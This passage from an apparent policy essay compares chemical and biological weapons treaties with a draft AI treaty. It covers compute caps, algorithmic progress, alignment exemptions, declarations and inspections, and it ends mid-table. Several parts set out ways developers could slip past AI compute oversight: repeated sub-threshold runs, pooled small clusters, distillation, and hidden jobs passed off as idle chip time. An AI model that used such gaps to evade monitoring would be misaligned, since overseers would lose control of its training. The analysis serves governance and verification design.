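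That comes to roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would first require a report. Alignment training on this scale could therefore make a model much more useful without reaching the draft's limits on training, although its separate restrictions on research might still apply. The comparison is limited as evidence of capability because people judged how well the models followed instructions, not whether they could solve harder problems. The trained models did worse on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed some of the original training text back in.

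*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training on human feedback affected a model's abilities differently depending on its size. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. After the training, the small ones did worse on a range of standard tests. The two largest did better when given no worked examples and about as well as before when given some. This is a problem for a treaty because a regulator who first asked for a trial on a small model might see the method weaken it, approve the method, and learn only later that it strengthens large models.

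Researchers also disagree about what counts as becoming more capable. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), studied models that developers had trained by rewarding correct answers to problems such as those in mathematics. This training adjusts a model towards high-scoring answers in much the same way as human feedback does, though it is not an alignment method. The trained models solved more problems than the originals on a single attempt, but fewer when both were given a large number of attempts. An official who measured single attempts would therefore report a large gain from the training, while one who allowed hundreds might report a loss. For most practical purposes the single attempt matters more, because users rarely have a way to pick one correct answer out of hundreds.

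*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, shows why safety test scores cannot establish a project's purpose. It combines the results of standard capability tests into one score for each of dozens of models, and compares those scores with the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores, including those for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, correlated strongly with general capability, though this does not show that safety research made the models more capable. A company could therefore build a more capable model, see its safety scores rise, and present the project as alignment research.

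These experiments are enough to rule out the assumption that honest safety work leaves capabilities unchanged. They don't show how much alignment research as a whole advances capabilities, because most of them concern one family of methods and the models from 2022 were far weaker than today's.

Leonard worried that countries would build a complete weapon piece by piece and call each piece defensive. A developer could approach superintelligence in the same way, with an alignment justification for each step. A treaty could prevent this by naming some systems that no purpose justifies, as the BWC's rule on delivery devices suggests. MIRI's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP comes close, although officials could grant carveouts from it. A model's design would be harder to judge than a bomb's, because developers build general-purpose models without a particular use in mind. Officials would probably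 have to rely on computing power or measured abilities instead.

Copying the BWC's silence on research would be a mistake for a treaty of this kind. A microbiologist who works out how to make a deadlier agent still has to grow it, store it and spread it, and the convention bans those later steps. A new training method may already exist as working code when its inventors finish their research, leaving no later step to ban. Britain's phrase "research aimed at production" would not help much either, because it would not cover an alignment team whose method unexpectedly improved a model.

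### Purpose tests and effect tests

The alternative is to judge research by how much it would increase AI capabilities, regardless of the researchers' purpose, as Article VIII of MIRI's draft does. The table compares the results, assuming a treaty restricted all AI research that failed its test.

| Project | Purpose test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an existing model for deception | Allowed | Allowed |
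| An honest safety method that greatly improves the model | Allowed | Restricted, if officials foresee the gain |
| Capability research that a company presents as safety work | Allowed, if officials believe the company | Restricted, if officials foresee the gain |
| A small improvement in the speed of a commercial product | Restricted | Allowed, if the gain is below the threshold |
| A safety method that a government could use for censorship | Allowed | Allowed, unless it also raises capabilities |

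Researchers can usually state their purpose before they begin, so a purpose test lets them find out early whether their work is allowed. But it doesn't prevent accidents or stop researchers whose lies about their purpose go undetected.

An effect test does not depend on anyone's honesty about motives, but it requires officials to forecast the research's effects. The human feedback experiments show how wrong a forecast based on small models could be. If officials waited for results instead, they could stop a team from publishing or using a method, but the team would already know how it worked. A strict effect test would also block some of the alignment research that a treaty most needs, such as methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

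The choice between the tests depends partly on how often useful safety methods also make AI systems much more capable. If they seldom do, a purpose test would exempt little of the research that the treaty was meant to slow, and officials could concentrate on catching capability research mislabelled as safety work. If the most useful methods generally do, the test would exempt much of that research. Training on human feedback is evidence that they do, while much of the work on testing and interpretability is evidence that they do not, so a treaty could reasonably treat these kinds of research differently.

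An exemption for alignment research could also combine tests of purpose and capability, as the conventions' rule on types and quantities suggests. A defence laboratory must have a protective purpose and must need the particular agent and amount it holds. An alignment team could likewise have to show that its question required the expected gain in capability. A team that wanted to know whether a model hides its intentions could often use an existing model, and would then have no justification for training a stronger one. A team studying how to supervise stronger models would have a better case, but officials would still have to decide how large a gain that case could justify.

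## Limits on how much may be made and where

Even a government with a good reason to make sarin may make only a limited amount. For Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, the CWC also sets fixed limits on quantity, the number of sites and the size of the equipment. These limits leave less room for dispute than the purpose test, because an inspector can measure a vessel without knowing what it is for.

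### The ladder for Schedule 1 chemicals

The highest limit applies to a country as a whole. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a member to hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time. It also allows a member to acquire no more than one tonne a year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or taking them from an old weapons stockpile. The yearly limit prevents a country from making a tonne, using it up and making another in the same year, which would keep the staff of a sizeable plant in practice, while the limit on holdings prevents it from saving a tonne a year and having ten after a decade. The tonne is a maximum, so a government must still justify any smaller amount it wants.

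The annex then limits where production may take place.

| Site | Yearly production | Purposes | Sites per country | Declared to the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Up to the national tonne | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | One | Yes |
| Other protective facility | Up to 10 kg | Protective | One | Yes |
| Other research or medical facility | Over 100 g, up to 10 kg | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No limit | Yes |
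| Small laboratory | Under 100 g | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No limit | No |

Only the single small-scale facility has limits on its equipment. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. Production lines must also run in batches, because continuous lines could produce far more with vessels of the same size. The plant could still exceed a tonne by running enough batches, so inspectors also check its output. But small vessels would make cheating slow, so a government that wanted an arsenal quickly would need to install larger ones.

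Protective work, which has no exemption for small amounts, is also allowed at fewer sites than medical work. A country may have any number of hospitals and universities each making up to 10 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, but only two sites making them for protection. The yearly declaration for a protective site other than the single small-scale facility must describe the production methods, while the declaration for a medical site need not.

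National law can cover amounts too small for international inspection. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* requires a licence to make or hold any Schedule 1 chemical, with a few exemptions for products such as shellfish-poison test kits and certain cancer treatments. Officials check that the amount suits the purpose and visit the laboratory with experts from the defence ministry's science agency, and a police adviser reviews its security. The licence sets the maximum amount the laboratory may hold. A British laboratory making 50 grams for medical research would therefore be supervised by the government even though it would not be subject to international inspection.

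### A worked example

Suppose a country wants to make 300 grams of nerve agent for mask tests at one defence laboratory, 4 kg for work on detectors at another, and 60 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for cancer research at a hospital. The total is 4.36 kg, less than half a percent of the one-tonne national limit.

| Site | Plan | Position under the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Mask laboratory | 300 g, protective | Allowed as the other protective facility; must be declared |
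| Detector laboratory | 4 kg, protective | Allowed as the single small-scale facility if its vessels are small enough; must be declared |
| Hospital | 60 g, medical research | Allowed; no declaration to the OPCW |

The country could also swap the two defence laboratories' roles, since 4 kg is within the 10 kg limit. Making the detector laboratory the single small-scale facility leaves it room to increase production, and means that the limits on vessels don't apply to the mask laboratory.

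Now suppose the air force wants to make 5 grams at its own laboratory to test masks for pilots. It may not, even though the hospital makes twelve times as much without telling the OPCW. The OPCW's guidance on Schedule 1 facilities allows each member one single small-scale facility, one other protective facility, and one or more facilities for research or medicine. The two defence laboratories already fill both places for protective work.

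The air force could still run its tests. The limits on sites apply to production, so one of the existing laboratories could make the 5 grams and ship them, recording the quantity, recipient and purpose in its yearly declaration. Or the country could close one of its two defence sites and open a new one, following the OPCW's procedure for verifying the change.

Cancer research is easy to classify because nobody would mistake it for defence. Research on an antidote to nerve agent is harder to classify because it is medical work that also protects people against chemical weapons. A government that called it medical could spread it over many sites and leave the smallest undeclared, while one that called it protective could use two at most. The numerical limits are precise, but a country can apply them only after somebody has decided what the work is for.

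### Why one tonne

A tonne is very little compared with a military arsenal. The OPCW (2023) verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, which India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention notes eight countries had declared, an average of about 9,000 tonnes each. If all 193 members held their full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3% of what those eight declared. These figures exclude anything governments have hidden. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports accusations that Russia and Syria have kept secret stocks.

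The one-tonne threshold also helps to separate laboratories from weapons plants. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, as reproduced by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, excludes plants with a capacity of less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals. It also excludes the single small-scale facility that a country is permitted. Without that exclusion, the facility might count as a weapons factory that the treaty required the country to destroy.

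The 100-gram limit is consistent with the one-tonne limit, because it would take 10,000 laboratories, each making just under 100 grams a year, to approach a tonne. The OPCW can therefore leave small medical laboratories alone with little risk that their output will add up to an arsenal.

These limits do not prevent an assassination, because any limit high enough for useful research also allows enough nerve agent to kill someone. After the attack in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW's head estimated that the attackers had used 50 to 100 grams of nerve agent, and said that research would need only 5 to 10 grams. According to the BBC's *Russian spy poisoning*, the OPCW then corrected the estimate and said the amount was probably a matter of milligrams. A hundred milligrams is one ten-millionth of a tonne, and a thousandth of what a small medical laboratory may make each year without declaring it.

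The ladder of limits is meant to prevent chemical warfare, and it works because the harm grows with the stock. An army needs many tonnes of agent to contaminate a battlefield, and half as much will cover roughly half the ground. The ban on hostile purposes has to cover any smaller use. A similar ladder could work for alignment research only if the danger there also grows steadily with some quantity that inspectors can measure.

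### Limits per run and national totals

Computation is the obvious thing to limit, and MIRI's draft treaty already does so. But the draft's main training limits apply to each training run, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit applies to a country's total for the year. The difference matters because the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

By Scher and colleagues' figures, a seven-day run on those chips would take about 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the reporting threshold of 10²². A laboratory that started a new run every week would perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, half as much as the largest run the draft permits, without having to report anything.

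The draft does not make clear whether this would count as 52 runs or one. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and includes large searches in which developers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. If the 52 runs were versions of the same experiment, they might count as a single run, and the laboratory would have needed approval. Unrelated experiments would presumably be counted separately. If the laboratory trained one model all year, stopping and restarting each week, an official could reasonably call that one run, but the draft has no explicit rule for adding the weeks together. Alignment researchers would need to know the answer because they routinely compare many versions of a model.

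Even a strict rule for adding up runs would not cap a country's total computation. A hundred separate laboratories with 16 chips each could together perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, fifty times the draft's ceiling for a single run. Their chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The draft forbids them to link their chips or move them to avoid monitoring, and it requires governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. It also lets the United States and China agree to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, which is its closest equivalent to the CWC's one-tonne limit.

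The draft's limit on unmonitored work is also much closer to its overall maximum than the CWC's is. Under the CWC, a small medical laboratory may make one ten-thousandth of the one-tonne national limit without declaring it. Under the draft, an unreported training run may be up to one hundredth the size of the largest permitted run, and a laboratory may do another the following week.

There is still good reason to limit single runs, because a hundred small models do not add up to one large model the way a hundred small bottles of sarin add up to a large one. If superintelligence would take an enormous run, a limit per run prevents it no matter how many small runs people do. The exception is distributed training, in which separate clusters of chips work on one model over a network. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists several possible responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored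 clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The draft restricts research on distributed training methods for the same reason.

A yearly total would instead limit how many experiments a laboratory could run, and so might slow the discovery of better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes a budget of this type, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month, which officials could renew automatically or only after an audit. He also considers limiting the hardware instead, for example to five H100s. The CWC uses both approaches, limiting how many kilograms a country makes and how many litres its main plant can process at once.

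### How a fixed cap wears out

A tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, so the treaty's limit has not loosened with time, but a limit on computation loosens as methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that had originally required 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The true rate may be much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least computation any model has needed to reach a given score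 has fallen about sixtyfold a year. The next table applies each rate to a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation originally needed to match a 10²⁴ run made three years later |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× (the draft's figure) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁷ |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 60× (MIRI's estimate) | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

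The bottom rows assume that very fast progress continues for three years, which a treaty restricting research would try to prevent. Ho also warns that the data behind all such estimates are poor, and that one of his own earlier figures may have been as much as nine times too fast. But even the slower rates are large relative to the differences between treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specified computation threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ in two others. At threefold a year, MIRI's cap would take a little over six years to become as permissive as a 10²⁷ cap is at the start. At tenfold, it would take three.

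A ban on research might not stop the erosion entirely. Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and an early example kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of the computation. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could distil those models into smaller ones without inventing anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that letting a finished model work longer on each answer can make it more capable without further training, so a cap on training would not cover the change.

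The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap. The draft lets its Director-General lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If the limits were divided by three each year, then after three years the ban on large runs would start at about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP instead of 10²⁴, and reporting would start at about 3.7 × 10²⁰ instead of 10²². The limit on unmonitored hardware would fall from 16 H100s to less than one.

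These cuts would affect alignment researchers early. A modest retraining of a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At first, researchers could do this without reporting it, but after three years of cuts they would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The experiment itself would be no more dangerous than before, but the lower limits would apply to it as well as to capability research unless the treaty gave alignment research a separate allowance.

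### Why ideas have no safe small amount

Limits on quantity make sense only if a small amount does little harm. That is true of sarin in war, and roughly true of computation when the worry is the size of a single model, but not of a new training method, which anybody can copy and which does not run out. If one small laboratory discovers a way to train models with a third of the computation, every developer who learns of it can do the same.

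Such discoveries can take very little computation. In a 2025 study, Barnett examined 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computation each one's experiments had used. A quarter needed a negligible amount. About half would still have been possible if no project could use more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or if nobody could own more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone would probably not dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

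The transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors' published experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could repeat them in about 42 minutes. A budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month would let a laboratory run them 25 times, but would let an alignment team retrain its 100-billion-parameter model only once. A cap of this kind could restrict safety experiments on large models and still fail to prevent an invention that changed the field.

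These figures understate the computation that research requires, since they cover only published experiments and leave out earlier failures, later tests at larger scale and whatever companies have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with a tight budget would probably learn to use less. Barnett studied only the main phase of training, before developers adjust a model's behaviour, so the results do not directly cover methods such as training on human feedback. He suggests that experiments on that later phase may have needed even less computation, because developers have usually devoted much less to it.

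The computation needed for new ideas has also been rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. Barnett estimates that if this continued, the typical such innovation in 2028 would need around 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research. The cap would help only with ideas that people had not already found using less computation.

Some ideas help much more in large training runs than in small ones, which is the best argument that a cap on runs can contain them. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about a sixth as much computation to do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP suggests an advantage of more than 20,000 times, though Ho calls that a heroic extrapolation because it goes five orders of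 magnitude beyond the experiments. If the pattern holds, a cap on training would deny developers much of the benefit of such ideas. Developers would still know the ideas, however, and a country that left the treaty could use them at full scale straight away.

A related difficulty is that cutting a laboratory's computing power may reduce its capability effects far less than proportionally. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the economics of AI research, assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its computing power to double its pace of progress at a given level of capability. If this is even roughly right, a laboratory with a hundredth of the computing power would still advance at about a tenth of the pace, although very small laboratories may not follow the same curve. By contrast, cutting a stock of nerve agent to a hundredth removes 99% of the weapon.

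A discovery also cannot be destroyed the way a stockpile can. Barnett rates both continued progress in methods and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse, but considers losing track of AI chips only difficult to recover from. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or more chips, but a few are enough to run it. The model is a file that people can copy, and other governments could not be sure that its owner had deleted every copy. An alignment laboratory that holds one copy of such a model to study already has the full amount that a quantity limit would restrict.

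### Compute allowances for alignment research

A treaty could still give alignment research an allowance of computation, as long as nobody expected the allowance to keep the research's discoveries from spreading. MIRI's draft has no such scheme. The table below adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's tiered limits to computation.

| Rule for Schedule 1 chemicals | Possible counterpart for alignment research | Main difficulty |
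|---|---|---|
| One tonne per country | A yearly national total of training computation | The total buys more every year as methods improve |
| Single small-scale facility with small vessels | One national centre allowed to exceed the general limit on training runs, with a cap on how many chips it may connect | A few officials would decide whose ideas got a proper test |
| One more protective site, up to 10 kg | A second centre with a smaller allowance, which could check the first one's results | Two centres are few for a field that does not agree on its methods |
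| Undeclared work under 100 g, except for protection | Undeclared small runs, perhaps only for medical and other specialised AI | Small runs are enough to discover many new methods |

The limit on sites would probably hinder alignment research more than it hinders chemical defence. Mask testing is an established procedure that two laboratories can handle for a whole country, but nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so shutting out small teams could do more harm. A better arrangement might let many teams propose experiments and send the large ones to a national centre, much as the air force in the example could use sarin made by another laboratory.

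It is less clear whether to deny alignment research the exemption for small projects, as the CWC denies it to protective work. One reason to deny it is that alignment researchers work on general-purpose models and their methods may improve those models, while work on a program for reading X-rays is unlikely to. But every student who adjusted a small model for a safety project would then have to declare it, and officials would have thousands of reports to read and little chance of spotting the important ones.

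A treaty would need a rule for adjusting the size of the allowance. A fixed number of FLOP lets a laboratory do more each year as efficiency improves, and a fixed share of a country's computing power could grow even faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that companies start by giving 5% of it to safety research. At that rate, 5% would be 64 times as much computation after three years, before counting any gain in efficiency. A treaty that stopped the growth in chips would avoid this, but under one that only limited their use, the safety allowance might outgrow the original ceiling on training.

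The CWC's limit on vessels may be the easiest rule to adapt. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A laboratory that only tested existing models for deception could therefore accept slow cables between its chips in return for a large allowance for running models. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the research. This arrangement would not suit a team that needed to train models, but it would use a physical feature of the laboratory to separate much of the low-risk work from the rest.

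For the remaining work, limits on where it is done would be more useful than limits on how much is made. A single copy of a dangerous model would be enough to do harm outside a secure centre, but the centre could keep it from leaving. A new method is harder to contain because researchers still know it when they leave. The treaty would need separate rules on what they could publish and where else they could use the method, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's tiered limits offer no precedent for these.

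## How chemical protective work is declared and inspected

A government that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for protection must describe the laboratory to the OPCW before it opens, forecast what the laboratory will make, and report afterwards on what it made. Inspectors then compare these documents with what they find there. Much of their work is checking quantities, which suits chemicals well but would suit only part of what an alignment laboratory does.

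### One laboratory's year

The mask laboratory from the earlier example makes 300 grams of nerve agent a year. If it were to open on 1 January 2028, this timetable would apply under the treaty annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Early July 2027, 180 days before opening | The government sends the laboratory's name, location and technical description, and identifies it as a protective facility |
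| 2 October 2027, at least 90 days before the year begins | The government forecasts which chemicals the laboratory will make in 2028, how much, when and why |
| Before opening | The government and the OPCW conclude a facility agreement, which sets out detailed inspection procedures |
| 30 days before any transfer abroad | The sending and receiving governments both notify the OPCW |
| 31 March 2029, 90 days after the year ends | The government reports what the laboratory did in 2028 |

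The early deadlines let the OPCW study the laboratory before it has made any nerve agent. The facility agreement follows a standard model, which leaves less to argue about when inspectors arrive. Changes to the laboratory, such as installing a larger vessel, also require 180 days' notice.

The report on the past year is much more detailed than the forecast. For each chemical, it gives the amount made, the production method, the listed ingredients used, the amount consumed and for what purpose, and every shipment within the country. It also gives the largest amount stored at any one time and the amount left at year's end.

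Inspectors can check these figures against each other. If the laboratory started with nothing, made 300 grams, used 220 and shipped 50, it should have 30 left. Inspectors can also check the ingredients, because a laboratory that used enough for 600 grams would have to explain why it reported making 300. The figure for the largest stock matters because a laboratory could otherwise build up a reserve in spring and run it down by December unnoticed.

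Transfers abroad get a further check because the sending and receiving governments both report them. Member states may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. In its report on the convention's operation in 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 29 such transfers during 2023, and both governments had declared 28 of them. Discrepancies were much more common for less dangerous chemicals, appearing in 567 of 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. Double reporting seems to work best when shipments are rare enough for officials to follow each one.

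### What inspectors have to establish

At a protective laboratory like this one, inspectors must verify that:

- it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals except the declared ones;
- the quantities match the declaration and are consistent with the declared need;
- nobody has diverted the chemicals to another use.

The annex sets a narrower aim for inspections of a country's single small-scale facility, where inspectors check that the declared quantities are correct and do not exceed a tonne. This seems backwards, because that facility is allowed to make a hundred times as much as the other protective site. The difference may matter little in practice, because inspectors' instructions generally include checking for diversion, according to the UK government's guide for inspected companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

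The OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country. An inspection of a Schedule 1 site has no time limit. At British sites, staff first brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors may then visit production areas, stores, laboratories, waste treatment and disused buildings. They can ask for samples, which the site's staff take while the inspectors watch. The annex also provides for monitoring with instruments installed on site.

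The inspectors then go through the records, normally for the previous three years, and work out a mass balance by comparing everything the site made or received with everything it used, sent out, lost or still holds. If missing records prevent them from completing the balance, or they cannot get enough access to rule out undeclared production, they may record an "uncertainty". This is the most serious of the three findings the guide describes, because it suggests to other members that the country may be breaking the treaty. Inspectors record lesser problems, such as an undeclared plant or a wrong address, as issues for further attention or requests for better information.

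Similar arithmetic can help inspectors judge whether the laboratory needed what it made. Suppose the laboratory says it used 220 grams of agent on mask tests, and each test takes half a gram. Reports on 440 tests would account for the full amount, but if the laboratory had reports on only 40, it would have to explain the other 200 grams. The count would not show whether the staff were also learning how to defeat another army's masks, since the same tests could serve both purposes.

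### Who declares and how often inspectors visit

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 24 countries had submitted forecasts of Schedule 1 work for 2026 by 31 March 2026. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) lists 21 that met the deadline of 2 October 2025. Finland was 11 days late, Serbia 26 and Belgium 34. An OPCW (2025) note records three late forecasts for the previous year. Such lateness is a minor failing, because all the forecasts for 2026 arrived before the year began.

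Russia is not among the 24, but this does not prove a breach, since a country that makes no Schedule 1 chemicals has no production to forecast. The list includes only governments that have declared production, so it cannot show whether another government should have. Germany is not on the list either. A country can send or receive Schedule 1 chemicals without being listed as a producer, and for 2024 both Russia and Germany declared transfers of these chemicals but no production facility.

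The OPCW's report on 2024 gives the number of sites open to inspection and how many its teams visited.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 8 |

The 200 inspections were fewer than the 241 a year the OPCW carried out before the pandemic. Members have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

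None of the 200 inspections produced an uncertainty, though 11 raised issues for further attention and 108 led to requests for better information in declarations. This is good evidence that declared sites keep usable records and let inspectors in, but much weaker evidence about undeclared sites.

Syria shows how much a declaration can omit. Between 2014 and the end of 2024, the OPCW raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration and resolved seven. The government amended the declaration 20 times, adding four research and development facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents, among other things. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at the Barzah research centre in November 2018. Six years later, they still lacked the technical information they needed to establish why it was there and close the matter.

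### The separate report on protective programmes

The facility declarations cover only sites that make Schedule 1 chemicals, so they leave out protective work done with harmless substitutes. The yearly report under Article X covers the whole national protective programme, and members must submit it whether or not they have a Schedule 1 plant.

Britain submits the two reports separately. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the government declared the country's 2024 chemical activities on 18 March 2025 and reported on that year's defence programme on 4 April. The convention has no routine inspections to check the defence report, which in this respect resembles the forms that BWC members exchange about their biological defence work.

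The OPCW's account of its protection work in 2024 does not give the number of countries that sent an Article X report, so it provides no basis for judging how widely members fulfil the reporting duty. It does mention efforts to make more use of a secure databank for the information, and notes that 48 members have offered assistance to others under the same article. Even a count of the reports would not show whether they were candid, since a government could describe its mask research in full and leave out a project that might alarm its neighbours.

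### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No member has yet used its right to demand a challenge inspection. The UK government guide says the inspected country would get 12 hours' notice and a large team could work around the clock for up to 84 hours. Britain and some other members have held exercises with the OPCW, which trains its inspectors for the task.

Governments seldom explain why they have not requested a challenge inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A challenge amounts to an accusation, and the accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could claim that they had cleared it. A few hundred grams of nerve agent would also be easy to move in 12 hours, although the inspectors might still find traces. A government that makes the first challenge may also expect one in return.

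Members have also had less confrontational options. In 2024, Ukraine asked the OPCW for a technical visit to its own territory after an incident near the front line. Two laboratories then found the riot control agent CS in the samples Ukraine provided. In Syria, the OPCW relied on special missions instead of a challenge inspection. Both arrangements need the cooperation of the government that controls the site. Throughout 2024, until it fell that December, the Syrian government denied access to the team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks. A challenge inspection would at least have legally obliged it to admit inspectors.

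### Secrecy and the national authorities

Governments would probably not have accepted inspections without protection for military and commercial secrets. The convention allows inspectors to seek only the information they need, and the OPCW limits which of its staff can see it. Some of the secrecy has lasted for decades. The OPCW's report on 2024 names seven of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons, but calls the eighth "a State Party" because its government asked for the name to be kept confidential.

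A site can also limit what inspectors see, which is called managed access. Staff may cover unrelated equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose a sample of files instead of reading all of them. The British guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because using it routinely would arouse suspicion. Before inspectors leave, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the site's consent.

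These officials work for Britain's national authority, the office that carries out the convention there. It is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and collects information from about 350 organisations a year. It sends Britain's declarations to the OPCW through a secure electronic system. As of April 2026, 69 OPCW members had registered for the system, and 42 of the 72 declarations on 2025 activities received by then had come through it (OPCW, 2026).

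The national authority also supervises work that the OPCW does not routinely inspect. In 2025, 11 British organisations held licences to make, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine, and two of them were permitted to produce the chemicals. Only one organisation in the country had enough Schedule 1 activity to require a yearly declaration. Companies that keep inadequate records or don't give inspectors enough access can be prosecuted.

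This division of labour relies on national governments, which are not all equally prepared. By the end of 2024, 164 of the 193 members had reported passing laws to carry out the convention, and 128 had laws covering all the measures the OPCW first looks for. National authorities also have mixed duties. The British authority helps inspectors do their work while making sure they stay within their powers and disrupt companies as little as possible.

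Even a well-run inspection system can become predictable. Since 2013, inspectors have visited Britain's declared Schedule 1 plant in every odd-numbered year and no even-numbered year. There is no sign that anyone has exploited this, and the OPCW could inspect sooner, but a government that wanted to cheat would notice the pattern.

### What an alignment laboratory could declare

An AI treaty could require a similar file on each laboratory that used an alignment exemption. The table below is inferred by analogy with the chemical declarations.

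| Chemical declaration | Counterpart for an alignment laboratory | What an inspector could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and plans of the site | Number and type of chips, and the connections between them | Nearly all of it, by counting chips and tracing cables |
| Chemicals made, with quantities | Models trained or modified, with the computation used | Most of it, if the chips keep reliable records |
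| Production methods | Training methods and code | Whether the code matches the description |
| Purpose of the chemicals used | The research question, and why it needs a model of that size | Whether the work fits the question, but not whether it has a second purpose |
| Amount in store | Copies of each model | That the declared copies exist, but not that there are no others |
| Recipients | Everyone who receives models, code or results | Formal transfers, if both parties report them |

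The mass balance has a fairly close counterpart in computing. An inspector could work out how much computation the chips could have performed in a year and subtract the jobs in the laboratory's records. Instruments on the chips could help show whether those records were complete. Inspectors might also ask the laboratory to repeat a randomly chosen part of a training run and check that it produced the same result.

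Small accounting errors would matter more for computing than they do for chemicals. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If the laboratory's records left 3% of this unexplained, the gap would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as the largest training run MIRI's draft allows. The same 3% error at a site making 10 kg of sarin would be 300 grams, enough to kill people but too little to supply an army. Chips are also idle some of the time, so an inspector could mistake a hidden job for idle time unless the chips record their own activity.

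Declaring methods would be riskier for an alignment laboratory than for a chemical one, because a reader could copy a training method without special ingredients. MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside some organizations, where they could learn methods that their own countries' developers would want. A treaty could instead let national authorities read the research and have international inspectors check only the chips and the computation. That would protect the methods better, but other countries would have to trust each government's judgment of its own laboratories' purposes.

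The OPCW can spend 21 inspector-days on a Schedule 1 visit because there are only 28 such sites. If there were 300 alignment laboratories, visiting each for the same length of time would take more than 6,000 inspector-days. The OPCW spent 3,530 on all its inspections and special missions in 2024. An AI inspectorate would therefore need a much larger staff or a way to avoid inspecting low-risk laboratories.

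### Checking amounts and checking purposes

Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under six rules for slowing AI development. The first two columns of this table summarize that list, and the third adds an assessment of what makes each rule easy or hard to check.

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
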